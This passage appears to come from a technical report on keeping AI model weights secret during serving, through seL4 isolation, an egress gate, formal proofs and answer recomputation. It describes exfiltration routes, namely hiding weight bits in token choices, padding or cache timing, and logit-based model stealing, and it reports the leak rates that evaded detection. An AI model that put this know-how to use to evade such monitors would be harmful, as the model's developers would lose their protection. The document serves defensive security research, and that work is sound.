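Without the last row, the estimates add up to between 12,000 and 19,000 lines. The key-release component and the loader also need cryptographic code, which would increase the total. These are guesses from similar programs, and real systems tend to grow. Heiser (2019) warned in *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy* that the trusted computing base is usually much larger than the microkernel. He guessed at 1,000 to 100,000 lines for each of the other parts a critical application might need, such as a driver or a network stack,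 and put a question mark after every number. The reference design's trusted code stays small because its drivers and network software handle only ciphertext or data that the gate has released. One convenient feature that bypasses the gate, such as a remote log, could undo this.

### What remains trusted

The processor must enforce the boundaries the kernel sets, and no software proof can compensate if it doesn't. The IOMMU removes some of the need to trust the GPU, because it stops a faulty GPU from reading the loader's memory. But the GPU must still erase its own memory before another job uses it, and it must not send weights over its direct links to equipment outside the compartment. Because NVIDIA's firmware is closed, an operator has to take much of this on trust.

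Other manufacturers' chips have similar problems. *Ascend-CC* (2024) is a research design for Huawei accelerators that protects the plaintext model from the host computer's privileged software, including its Linux kernel. However, the accelerator's own control processor starts a minimal Linux kernel, so a smaller copy of Linux still runs on the card that holds the plaintext.

Boot code runs before the isolation kernel and could start it with the wrong access rights. Heiser lists correct boot code among the assumptions of the seL4 proofs. Attestation can show which boot code ran, but not whether it is correct. In its 2025 outline, Anthropic also relied on its cloud providers for physical security and the hypervisor, because sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator wasn't yet well established.

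The trusted computing base also includes the process for signing updates, which is easy to overlook because it runs elsewhere. Anyone who can get a modified gate signed can remove its limit, and attestation will still report that approved software is running. The build server, the compiler and the people who approve changes must therefore be trusted too, even though none of them handles a weight. Anthropic is exploring arrangements in which other parties check the code and run independent key servers, so that an attacker would have to compromise more than one organization.

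### Why small size helps twice

A smaller program starts with fewer bugs. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of 1–3 bugs per 1,000 lines, which gives 10–30 bugs in a program of 10,000 lines and 30,000–90,000 in an operating system of 30 million lines. Most bugs can't leak anything, and a server runs only part of its operating system. But if one bug in a hundred were useful to a thief (a figure chosen only for illustration), the operating system would have 300–900 such bugs, and the small program would probably have none.

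"Probably none" is weak protection against an attacker with a large budget, and this is where proof comes in. The cost of proof falls faster than the size of the system. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, analysed 15,018 lemmas (intermediate results in a proof) from seL4 and two other large projects, with about 215,000 lines of proof in total. The length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the length of the statement it proved. Their earlier work had found that human effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof. If the same holds for whole systems, a specification of size $S$ costs about

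$$V = cS^2,$$

where $c$ is a constant. A specification ten times as long would then take a hundred times the effort.

Dividing the system into $k$ equal, independent modules reduces the cost to

$$k \cdot c\left(\frac{S}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{V}{k}.$$

A single specification of 5,000 lines would take $25{,}000{,}000c$ of effort, while five of 1,000 lines would take $5{,}000{,}000c$, a fifth as much. The real saving is smaller because each module's specification must also describe how it interacts with the others. If that adds 20 percent to each specification, the total rises to $7{,}200{,}000c$, or 29 percent of the effort for the single specification. Someone also has to prove that the modules together meet the overall specification.

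The blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) gives figures for a rough check on whole systems. seL4 has 4,900 lines of specification and 165,000 lines of manually written proof. If proof size grows with the square of specification size, the verified hypervisor SeKVM, with 1,700 lines of specification, should have about 20,000 lines of proof. It has 24,000. The verified kernel CertiKOS, with 1,400 lines of specification, should have about 13,000 but has 95,000. The square law may describe the trend, but it is too unreliable for a developer to set a budget with. Matichuk and colleagues studied only proofs that people guided by hand, and proof size may scale differently with automated tools.

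Dividing the kernel won't help much, because nearly everything in a microkernel depends on everything else. The key-release component, the loader and the gate are better candidates. Heiser reports early experiments in which automated tools could verify LionsOS components of similar size separately, because seL4 enforces the boundaries between them. *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems* (Andronick, Klein and Murray, 2012) explains that a complete argument for the whole design would require proofs that the kernel isolates components, that each trusted component behaves as its model describes, and that the model of all the components running together matches the real system.

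### Does confinement just move the problem to the gate?

Every answer depends on the weights, so the gate must let some information about them through. A compromised serving engine could hide a few bits of the weights in its choice of words, and the output would still look like ordinary tokens. A gate that could detect such messages would probably need its own language model, and nobody knows how to write a short specification for that.

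The gate therefore only has to limit how much data leaves, without judging what the data means. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the attack. That is 1 percent of a one-terabyte model. The paper also finds that text compresses much better than weights, so a developer can set a tighter limit without hurting customers. The compression software can run inside the large compartment, where it doesn't have to be trusted, because the gate counts only the bytes that come out.

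Counting bytes is simple enough to do in both the gate's software and separate hardware. The SL5 Standard calls for hardware that caps the rate of outgoing data even if other defences fail. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, similarly notes that a network cable's maximum speed holds even when someone violates the security protocols. A bug in the gate's software would then expose data no faster than the cable can carry it.

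The objection is right that the gate becomes critical, but the remaining problem is much easier than the original one. An attacker who could once have copied the model in an afternoon now has to extract it slowly. This protection works only because weights are large. An attacker could still take something smaller, such as the model's architecture, a new training method or a customer's private message, without exceeding the limit. How low the limit has to be and what could be proved about the data that does leave are separate questions.

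### Training and other poor fits

Serving suits this design because requests and answers are small and the software inside usually needs no human attention. Training is harder. Confinement can handle the constantly changing code, since the design doesn't depend on what that code does, but the SL5 Standard's stricter rule that only tested and signed code may run near the weights would slow research considerably.

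The bigger difficulty is getting results out. A graph of the training error is only a few kilobytes and can pass through the gate. A researcher who wants to study a model's internal values on a laptop may need many gigabytes, so the analysis has to happen inside and only a summary can leave. The SL5 Standard suggests combining results before they leave, or exporting only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside could carry out. Debuggers would also have to be put back, though an engineer could use them from a terminal inside the protected facility. *Confidential Inference Systems* excludes training and interpretability research from its scope.

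Training across several sites is the ordinary AI laboratory workload that fits worst. The sites normally exchange updates about as large as the model itself, but the SL5 Standard would keep each Weight Enclave in one building and send anything above the limit on encrypted physical media. The standard acknowledges that this may make such training infeasible, and suggests a speculative alternative in which sites doing a form of reinforcement learning exchange updates once a day by courier. Generating huge amounts of synthetic text to train other models causes a similar problem, because the legitimate output may be as large as the weights. Small models are also a problem, because even a low limit could let all of a small model's weights out within days. If a developer installs a model on a customer's own servers, the weights have to leave the building, so the customer's machines would need the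 same kernel, loader and gate.

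## What it means to keep weights confidential while serving answers

A useful confidentiality theorem has to specify what information about the weights may leave the server and establish that nothing else does. A theorem that no such information leaves would be false for any working server, because the egress gate has to release answers that depend on the weights.

### Noninterference

The strictest form of secrecy is noninterference, which means that changing the secret changes nothing an observer can see. To state it exactly, treat the server as a machine that moves from one state to the next, where a state includes everything in memory. Write $s \sim t$ if the observer can't tell the states $s$ and $t$ apart, perhaps because they differ only in the weights. The system has noninterference if, for every such pair and every action $a$,

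$$s \sim t \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{step}(s,a) \sim \mathrm{step}(t,a),$$

where $\mathrm{step}(s,a)$ is the state after the action. Two states that look alike at the start will look alike after one step, and therefore after two, and so on. A proof only has to examine each kind of step once to cover runs of any length.

A program that only counts incoming requests satisfies noninterference, but a model server doesn't, because its answers depend on the weights. Suppose two servers differ only in their weights, and someone asks both for the capital of Australia. If one answers "Canberra" and the other "Sydney", that person can now distinguish two states that looked the same before. To restore noninterference, the server would have to give the same answer whatever its weights were, which would make the weights useless.

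### A specification that permits answers

In security research, *declassification* means deliberately releasing information that depends on a secret. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes a new verified hypervisor from Amazon's cloud division. Its confidentiality property is that a virtual machine's state stays hidden except for permitted flows of declassified information.

One way to permit answers would be to ignore the output channel and require noninterference everywhere else. But a server that printed its weights as text would then pass. The specification has to define which answers are allowed. Let $f(W,r)$ be the answer that a model with weights $W$ should give to request $r$, according to a written definition of the model rather than whatever the program happens to return. For any two sets of weights $W$ and $W'$ and any approved requests $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the rule is:

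$$\text{if } f(W,r_i)=f(W',r_i)\text{ for every } i,\ \text{ then }\ \mathrm{View}(W,r_1,\dots,r_n)=\mathrm{View}(W',r_1,\dots,r_n).$$

The view is everything the observer can see, including the size and number of messages and, if the observer has a clock, their timing.

For example, a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, could output "yes" for a whole number $x$ if $ax > b$ and "no" otherwise. With weights $(2, 5)$ or $(2, 5.5)$, it outputs "no" for every number up to 2 and "yes" from 3 onwards. Since the answers always match, the rule requires that the observer see exactly the same thing in both cases. A server breaks the rule if it also displays the margin $ax - b$, which for $x = 3$ is 1 with the first weights and 0.5 with the second, or if it takes measurably longer to process 5.5 than 5.

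If equal answers always produce equal views, an observer could in principle work out everything in the view from the requests and the approved answers. That is about as much secrecy as a useful server can offer. How much secrecy this provides depends heavily on the definitions of $f$ and the approved requests, such as whether an answer is only text or also includes the model's scores for each token. Heiser points out that no proof can show that a specification has every property people expect of it, because those expectations are informal.

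A confined AI stack requires a weaker theorem, because nobody can prove that a possibly malicious stack computes $f$. Engineers can still prove that the observer's view depends on the weights only through the messages the gate releases. The stack could hide weight data in those messages, so the developer also has to limit how much data the messages can carry or check that they match $f$.

### Sampling, logs, errors, timing and checkpoints

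A language model usually picks each token at random, with probabilities based on its scores, so a request can have many correct answers. The rule could compare the probabilities of different views, but it is easier to treat the random numbers as part of the request. A program can expand a short random seed into all the numbers that sampling needs, so each pair of request and seed has one correct answer. The untrusted software must not choose the seed, because it could try about a thousand seeds and keep one whose answer encodes the next ten bits of the weights, even though the model would still have generated every word.

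Logs are also outputs, but they have different readers than the answers do. If the server copies its log to an outside monitoring company, that company becomes an observer. The specification can require detailed logs to stay inside the protected area and allow only fixed fields, such as a request number and a token count, to leave.

Error messages can reveal internal values, as in the Triton flaw. Returning the same error code for every failure removes most of that information. But whether an error occurs may still depend on the weights, for instance if some weights make a calculation overflow. This can reveal up to one bit per request, so the specification has to count the error as an answer.

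A malicious server can leak more through the timing of its answers. Suppose it sends 1,000 answers a second and can delay each one by any of 16 amounts that an outsider can tell apart. Each delay then carries four bits, so the server leaks 4,000 bits a second. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 63 years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take less than a tenth of a second, which is another reason to keep the key away from the AI stack.

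Checkpoint export needs separate treatment because a checkpoint contains all the weights. Plaintext export can't count as an approved answer. Encrypted export can be safe, but the ciphertext changes when the weights change, so the rule as written would reject it. Cryptographers solve this by relaxing the rule so that two views count as alike if nobody without the key can tell the ciphertexts apart with a realistic amount of computing power. The theorem then depends on the strength of the cipher and the secrecy of the key, and the observer can still see the file's size and when it was exported.

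### The refinement problem

Engineers often prove secrecy for a short abstract specification and then prove that the code refines it. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, estimate that this made their secrecy proof about ten times cheaper than working on the kernel's C code directly. By their definition, a concrete system $C$ refines an abstract one $A$ if, from any starting state and for any sequence of actions, everything $C$ can do is something $A$ can do:

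$$\mathrm{behaviours}(C) \subseteq \mathrm{behaviours}(A).$$

This works for functional correctness, but it can fail for secrecy when the abstract specification leaves choices open.

Suppose the specification lets each message end with a padding byte of any value. The observer might then see any of 256 values, whatever the weights are. If "secure" means that the set of possible views is the same for all weights, this specification is secure. But a programmer could fill the byte with the next eight bits of the weights. That code is a valid refinement, because the specification allows any value, and it leaks the weights one byte per message. The order in which a server returns its answers can also leak the weights. Three finished answers can be returned in six different orders, which is enough to encode about 2.6 bits.

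The remedy is for the specification to settle everything the observer can see, for example by setting the padding to zero and fixing the order of the answers. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues used a form of noninterference that refinement preserves, which meant settling choices such as which part of the system runs next. In their configuration, seL4 gives each partition turns of a fixed length in a fixed order, so one partition's secrets can't affect when another runs. The drawback is that a busy partition can't take over time that an idle one isn't using.

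A model server's choice between two tokens with almost equal scores is much harder to fix in advance. GPUs add long lists of numbers in an order that can vary with the load, and because computers round intermediate results, $(a+b)+c$ may differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. That difference can decide which token the server returns. A specification that accepts either token describes real hardware accurately, but it also lets malicious software leak the next bit of the weights by using it to choose the token.

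### Counting the bits

A choice among $N$ possible values can carry at most $\log_2 N$ bits. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) puts GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens, so each token carries at most about 16.6 bits. For a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the limit is exactly 17 bits.

Let $G$ be everything the gate releases, and let $I(W;X)$ be the number of bits by which seeing $X$ reduces an observer's uncertainty about the weights. If the view depends on the weights only through $G$, then

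$$I(W;\mathrm{View}) \;\le\; I(W;G) \;\le\; \log_2(\text{number of possible values of } G).$$

So the theorem about the gate turns a question about secrecy into one about capacity. Take a one-terabyte model, which is $8\times10^{12}$ bits, and a service that emits a million tokens a second. If malicious software could use every bit of every token, sending out the whole model would take

$$\frac{8\times10^{12}}{10^{6}\times 17} \approx 470{,}600\ \text{seconds} \approx 5.4\ \text{days}.$$

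If only 1 percent of the capacity could carry weight data, leaking the weights would take about 545 days. The model might have lost most of its value by then.

A thief who used all 17 bits in each token would produce gibberish, and customers would complain. Text that reads naturally can carry less. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that good hiding schemes can use nearly all of the natural variety in a model's answers. A more cautious attack deviates only where tokens are nearly tied. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested one that hid between 0.10 and 0.18 bits in each token, depending on the model. The 545-day figure assumes one percent of 17 bits, or 0.17 bits per token, so it fits this cautious attack but may be too long for a bolder one. It also assumes that the thief wants an exact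 copy. If the weights use 16 bits each and the thief accepts a rougher version with 4, the time falls to about 136 days.

A limit on each machine changes the calculation only if the thief controls few machines. With $k$ machines that can each leak $L$ bits a second, stealing $S$ bits takes

$$T = \frac{S}{kL}.$$

The table divides the same traffic equally among 1,000 machines.

| Share of capacity that carries weight data | Thief controls 1 machine | 100 machines | All 1,000 |
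|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 15 years | 54 days | 5.4 days |
| 1 percent | About 1,500 years | 15 years | 545 days |

Each compromised machine can send a different part of the model. The machines normally run the same software, so a flaw that lets an attacker into one probably lets the attacker into all of them. A limit on how much each machine can send must therefore be low enough to be safe when multiplied by the number of machines, unless a separate limit covers the whole service.

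Suppose the developer wants stealing the weights to take at least two years even if every machine is compromised. The whole service can then release at most about 127,000 bits a second, or 127 per machine. Without compression, that is about seven tokens a second from a machine that produces 1,000. Compression allows more tokens, but a byte limit strict enough to protect the weights by itself could still slow the service down, so researchers have looked for ways to reduce how much information each token can carry instead.

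### Checking answers by recomputing them

If the request, the weights and the seed determine the answer, a second computer can calculate what the answer should have been. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a system in which the service records each request, answer and seed, and an isolated machine checks a random selection with trusted software. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it because the checker already has the full text and can process all the tokens at once, which typically uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently as generating them one by one.

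Rounding complicates the comparison. *DiFR* (2025) uses a statistical test to judge whether the differences are small enough to be harmless numerical noise or whether the server departed from the agreed model and settings. The test can also catch an ordinary software fault or a server running the wrong model, so a departure isn't necessarily theft.

A thief who wants to stay unnoticed can use only tokens that the checker would accept. A position carries no hidden data if the checker accepts only one token there, and at most one bit if it accepts two. In the 2025 experiments, rounding made more than one token possible at about 2 percent of positions. With two acceptable tokens at each of those positions, the thief could hide an average of at most 0.02 bits per token. The measured limit for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters was looser, at under 0.5 percent of full capacity. At 0.5 percent,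 the theft in the example above would take about three years instead of 5.4 days.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues ran four open models and found that even on honest servers, between 0.4 and 1.75 percent of tokens differed from the recomputed ones. Between 41 and 87 percent of answers contained at least one difference, so an alarm that reacted to every difference would be useless. Their method collects evidence over many answers and separately examines differences where the competing scores were far apart, since rounding rarely explains those. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent, however long it runs.

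An attacker who didn't know the seed triggered this alarm in every simulated run, typically within 6 to 14 answers. The researchers also tested an alarm that went off at the first token the 2025 method would classify as dangerous. It missed the attack and went off in every honest run, though the 2025 paper had deliberately not specified when to raise an alarm.

An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch because they can restrict their changes to near ties. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the new method detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token in every run. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it never detected a leak of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers. At 0.030 bits per token, leaking the example terabyte would take more than eight years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,400 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such slow leaks may be tolerable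 for the weights but not for small secrets.

The false-alarm guarantee holds only while the requests, model and serving software resemble those used for calibration. A developer who updates the serving software every two weeks may have to recalibrate each time. The checker must also be trustworthy and have its own plaintext copy of the weights. If an attacker controls the checker or can predict which answers it will check, only the gate's byte limit still protects the weights.

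### What correct answers reveal

Recomputing answers can't detect information about the weights that correct answers already contain. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used such information to recover the final layer of several OpenAI models, sending requests as an ordinary customer would.

A language model's last step multiplies $h$ internal numbers by a matrix to get a score for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary:

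$$z = M\,g(p).$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $g$ is everything the model does before the last layer, and $M$ is a matrix with $l$ rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and $h$ columns. The vocabulary is much larger than $h$; the LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and an $h$ between 4,096 and 8,192. Every list of scores is a linear combination of the $h$ columns of $M$, so an attacker who collects more than $h$ lists can find $h$ by counting how many are linearly independent. A standard matrix calculation then recovers $M$, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

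The services didn't publish complete lists of scores, but OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers pushed four tokens at a time into the top five and compared them with a fifth token. By repeating this across the vocabulary, they recovered the whole list of scores apart from one constant.

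Carlini and colleagues extracted the complete final layers of two small models, ada and babbage, with requests that cost about $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the hidden dimension, $h$, and estimated that extracting the full layer would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed the sizes. The researchers saw no obvious way to extract a second layer, because the calculations before the final layer aren't linear.

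According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google and then OpenAI restricted requests that both asked for log-probabilities and adjusted scores, which made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Providers that had never let customers adjust scores, such as Anthropic, weren't vulnerable. By 2026, major models no longer accepted the particular requests the attack used, according to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026).

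*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) refines the recovery of the final layer and shows that the scores can also reveal a bottleneck in the layer beneath it. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that rounding leaks extra information when a service adds a customer's adjustment to a score. They extracted a small model's output layer, up to a change of coordinates, from the chosen tokens alone. Hiding the probabilities therefore does not fully protect the weights if customers can still adjust scores.

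If $f$ accepts adjustments and returns log-probabilities, a user can compute the model's final layer from approved answers, and the system would still meet its specification. The only remedy is to approve less.

Distillation, which means training another model on the answers, works even when the answers are plain text. *From Models to Services* (2026) calls this functional imitation, as opposed to exact extraction of the parameters. The imitator's model has different weights and won't match the original on every request, but it may be good enough for the imitator's purposes.

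A rate limit alone doesn't show how large the risk of imitation is. It determines how long it takes to smuggle out a terabyte of weights, but an imitator doesn't need the weights. The example service produces about 470 billion tokens in 5.4 days. A customer who buys a thousandth of them has 470 million tokens of training text, all correct and all within the limit. How much a new model learns from them depends on the questions the customer asked, which the gate's byte count doesn't measure.

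Carlini and colleagues left open whether exact extraction is more dangerous than distillation. Their blog post said that neither had generally been more cost-effective than training one's own model. That may no longer be true, since it depends on the prices of answers and training. Developers can cap each customer's use and look for suspicious patterns, though the researchers warned that attackers can often evade such detection.

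### The limit of a kernel proof

A kernel proof can show that software in one compartment can reach the network only through the gate. The seL4 confidentiality theorem supports this kind of claim but doesn't cover fine-grained timing. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes continuing work that may narrow this gap by proving that seL4 prevents timing leaks through the processor's internal state. That proof relies entirely on a new contract specifying what the hardware must guarantee.

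A kernel proof cannot show what the approved answers reveal, because the kernel's specification describes memory, messages and access rights but doesn't define the model. The proof holds whether the answers contain a recipe, evidence about the model's final layer or text for training an imitator. It would hold even if someone had trained the model to output its own weights in response to a secret phrase. Recomputing the answers wouldn't catch this either, because the checker would get the same output.

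## What the seL4 proofs establish and assume

The reference design depends on an isolation kernel, and the best-studied candidate is seL4, a microkernel of 10,000–12,000 lines. Researchers have proved that its code follows its specification and that it can isolate programs from one another. The proofs hold only under stated conditions, several of which are hard to meet on an AI server.

### Capabilities

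seL4 does very little by itself. Heiser lists threads, address spaces, calls between programs, a signalling mechanism, limits on processor time, and the handling of interrupts and hardware errors. File systems, network software and device drivers all run as ordinary programs, without the hardware privilege that would let them read each other's memory.

A program can use an object, such as a page of memory or a channel to another program, only if it holds a capability. A capability is a token that identifies one object and the ways its holder may use it. The kernel keeps capabilities in its own memory, so programs can't forge them. A holder can pass on a copy with the same or fewer rights, and an owner can cancel the copies later. In the reference design, the AI stack would hold capabilities for its own memory and for the buffer it shares with the egress gate, but none for the network card.

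Capabilities also prevent the confused deputy attack. For example, the AI stack could send a logging program a message to write, with the gate's settings file as the destination. The attack can succeed if the system checks only whether the logging program may write to that file. Under seL4, the AI stack would have to supply a capability for the settings file, which it doesn't have. Heiser notes that all mainstream operating systems rely on access lists, which leave them open to this attack.

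seL4 also uses capabilities to control memory. When it starts, it gives capabilities for all free memory to the first program, which divides the memory among the others. A program must provide the memory for any thread it has the kernel create, so no program can use up the kernel's memory and halt other programs.

### From the specification to the machine code

The main proof starts from an abstract specification, which defines what each request to the kernel does. McInerney's *seL4 verification* outlines two levels below it, a more detailed design specification and then the C code. Each level refines the one above it, so the C code can do only what the abstract specification allows.

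This link, functional correctness, rules out coding errors in the kernel, including out-of-bounds reads like the one behind Heartbleed. C doesn't define what happens when a program reads past the end of an array, so the researchers had to prove that seL4 never does it. *seL4 Proofs*, from the seL4 Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the kernel, also lists null pointer dereferences, memory leaks and arithmetic exceptions among the errors the proof excludes. As with the copy function, functional correctness alone doesn't guarantee secrecy.

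A separate step checks that the machine code behaves as the C code does. This is needed because GCC, the compiler seL4's developers use, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and could contain bugs or interpret an ambiguous C statement differently from the proof. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, a post on Heiser's blog, describes an automated tool that translates both the C and the machine code into a common form. The tool then uses SMT solvers, programs that search for a case in which a logical statement fails, to show that short matching pieces of the two behave identically. This removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. The method became much harder on 64-bit processors because the number of possible values grows exponentially with the word size.

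The security proofs show that the specification provides integrity, availability and confidentiality, and functional correctness extends these properties to the C code. Integrity means a compromised AI stack couldn't rewrite the gate, and availability means the stack couldn't interfere with the gate's access to its own resources. Confidentiality, a form of noninterference, means the network driver couldn't learn the weights by reading memory or by examining traces the AI stack left in the kernel's data.

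These guarantees depend on which components hold which capabilities. If an engineer mistakenly gives the AI stack a capability for the network card, the weights can still be sent out, even though the theorems remain true. For one 32-bit Arm configuration, researchers also verified the program that sets up the capabilities when the system starts. That proof rules out mistakes in carrying out the planned assignment of capabilities, but someone still has to check the plan itself.

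### What the proofs cost

The often-quoted figure of about 20 person-years for verifying seL4, which Kleppmann uses, includes work on tools and frameworks that later projects could reuse. Heiser excludes that work and puts the first functional-correctness proof at 11 person-years. That proof has 200,000 lines and covers 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. Proofs for security properties, new processors and new features have since brought the total to well over a million lines.

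Verifying seL4's 8,500 lines took 11 person-years, or about 770 lines per person-year. The reference design's key-release component, loader and gate total an estimated 2,000–7,000 lines, so at this rate they would take roughly 3 to 9 person-years to verify, excluding cryptography. The work might take less time, since these programs are simpler than a kernel and the tools now exist. A developer could reuse the kernel proof without further proof work, but only for the exact configuration it covers, and even a trivial-looking change to the kernel may invalidate it.

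### The assumptions, applied to an AI server

The proofs assume that the kernel's assembly code is correct. On Arm, this code is about 340 lines long, according to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, and is mostly for entering and leaving the kernel and controlling hardware directly. Experts can review that much code by hand, and running a language model on the kernel doesn't make the review harder.

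The assumption that the hardware works correctly is harder to justify. An AI server's processor is a large, closed design, and the confined AI stack can run any instructions on it. If the stack could use a Rowhammer attack to change the kernel's record of access permissions for a memory page, the isolation would fail even if seL4 had no bugs.

Boot code is a gap in the proof and also a practical problem. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) includes a proposal by Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality to redesign how the kernel starts. On Arm, seL4 currently fixes its map of physical memory at compile time, which suits small devices, but Arm servers supply the map only when they start. On x86, the kernel expects the processor to be in an older mode than the one server firmware leaves it in. Schwyn would move these decisions into a separate program that runs first and gives the kernel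 a list of resources. The boundary between verified and unverified code would then be clearer, but a wrong list could still give the AI stack access to the loader's memory.

The most serious gap is direct memory access by devices, because the kernel's proofs cover only what programs can do. A small controller might do without such devices, but an AI server can't, because its GPUs, network cards and disks all access memory directly. The reference design relies on the IOMMU to restrict them, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* states that no verified configuration covers the IOMMU, the debugging interfaces or the kernel's startup. A developer would therefore have to verify the IOMMU's set-up code separately. Heiser's group at UNSW Sydney lists a clean model for IOMMU support among its current projects.

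### Which processors have which proofs

The proofs differ by processor type because the kernel controls each type differently. The table shows their status in late 2026. It is based mainly on *The seL4 verification project*, by Heiser's group, Trustworthy Systems, and on later announcements by the seL4 Foundation.

| Processor type | Functional correctness of the C code | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code |
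|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with support for virtual machines | Yes | None listed | None listed |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, completed in 2026 | None listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| x86-64 | Yes | None listed | None listed |

Most AI servers use x86-64 processors, where seL4's proof coverage is weakest. A developer who wanted the confidentiality theorem on x86-64 would have to pay for a new proof. Some of NVIDIA's systems combine its GPUs with a 64-bit Arm processor, so the new Arm proofs are closer to what a laboratory could use. However, those proofs apply only to particular configurations, and the documented ones are for small embedded boards.

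The Arm work is also relevant because the reference design would probably run Linux in a virtual machine. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft, which extended the proofs, writes in the summit abstracts that the proofs now cover virtual processors and floating-point units. The contents of both can remain in physical registers after the kernel switches to another program, so the researchers needed new proof techniques to show that nothing leaks this way.

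The seL4 Foundation announced in 2026 that the proof of functional correctness on RISC-V was complete for a version of seL4 that gives each program a strict budget of processor time. Its *Development Roadmap* had scheduled the proof of that version's C code for the third quarter of 2027. These budgets could stop a runaway AI stack from using up the processor time the gate needs.

### One core or many

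All of these proofs cover a kernel running on a single processor core, while AI servers often have more than a hundred cores. On one core, the kernel can usually finish a request before it begins another. With two cores, one might remove a program's access to a page while the other is still using the old record of that access, and single-core proofs don't cover this case.

Every core needs a trusted kernel beneath the AI stack. If an operator ran seL4 on one core and Linux directly on the rest, Linux would have full hardware privilege on its own cores and could read the loader's memory.

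seL4's existing multicore version shares one kernel among the cores and protects it with a lock, so only one core can be in the kernel at a time. Nobody has completed a proof of this version. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney reports in the seL4 Foundation's summit abstracts that it can add around 50 percent to the cost of critical kernel operations. The percentage is high partly because those operations are so fast to begin with.

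Zhu's alternative is a multikernel, which runs an independent copy of seL4 on each core. Each copy manages its own part of memory, so it needs no lock and keeps the speed of the single-core version. The design is also much closer to the kernel that researchers have already verified, but they still have to prove that the copies start with separate resources and that the memory they deliberately share is safe. Moving a running program between cores also becomes more complicated. Heiser says verification of the multikernel is in progress.

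For an AI server, the multikernel's main advantage is probably the easier proof. GPUs do most of the computation, so the CPU may spend little time in the kernel. If kernel operations took 2 percent of the running time, making them 50 percent slower would add only 1 percent to the total.

### Timing channels and time protection

The confidentiality proof covers the data that programs store but not how long their actions take. Suppose the AI stack and the network driver share a processor cache. The AI stack can send a 1 by reading enough memory to push the driver's data out of the cache, or a 0 by doing nothing. The driver then times a read of its own data and interprets a slow read as a 1, so the two programs can communicate without touching memory they lack permission to use.

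This could undermine the reference design, because the untrusted network driver sits beyond the gate. A malicious driver could receive the weights through the cache and send them in packets that bypass the gate. If the channel carried a million bits a second (a rate chosen for illustration), leaking a terabyte would take about 93 days. A hardware cap on outgoing traffic would still apply. It would also help to verify that the driver sends only what the gate has released, or to move the driver to another machine.

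Time protection is the operating system's defence against timing channels. The kernel gives each compartment its own part of the shared caches. When a core switches between compartments, the kernel clears the smaller caches that it can't divide, and it makes every switch take the same time so that the time spent clearing doesn't leak information. The kernel can do this only if the processor lets it divide or clear all the relevant internal state. According to Heiser's blog, existing processors generally don't, because their specifications leave out timing. His group worked with the designers of an open RISC-V processor at ETH Zurich and found that small hardware changes were highly effective.

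The proof of time protection is unfinished. In the summit abstracts, Sison (2026, *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*) reports that a new approach to one part of the work has removed the main reason it kept breaking seL4's existing correctness proofs. He has also developed ways for one compartment to send data to another without opening a timing channel in the opposite direction, but he has yet to verify that they work as intended. These mechanisms run on a RISC-V research chip. An x86-64 or Arm server would need a manufacturer to promise equivalent hardware behaviour, and then a proof for that processor.

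### What has to run on top of seL4

seL4 alone provides no way to read a disk or send a packet. LionsOS, from Heiser's group, supplies these services as small separate programs, which the designer selects and connects in advance. Each program has one job. For instance, a driver only operates its device, and another program shares the device among its users. This division helps explain why the LionsOS Ethernet driver is much shorter than the Linux one. The fixed layout also suits the reference design, where the list of permitted connections is short and should rarely change.

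If a device has no native driver, LionsOS can run an unmodified Linux driver in a dedicated virtual machine and use the IOMMU to limit the device's access to memory. An NVIDIA GPU would almost certainly need this arrangement.

LionsOS is still being verified, and Heiser expects that work to finish in 2027. His group is rewriting parts of it in Pancake, a low-level language that resembles C but has a simpler formal meaning. In the seL4 Foundation's abstracts, Miki Tanaka says researchers can verify Pancake programs by writing a proof by hand or by translating the program for an automated tool that uses SMT solvers.

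Other teams verify existing C code. Michal Podhradsky of the security company Galois reports that his team used a tool called CN to verify an Ethernet driver for a deployed system. The team had to work out a model of the device from Intel's datasheet and replace the calls to seL4 with simplified stand-ins.

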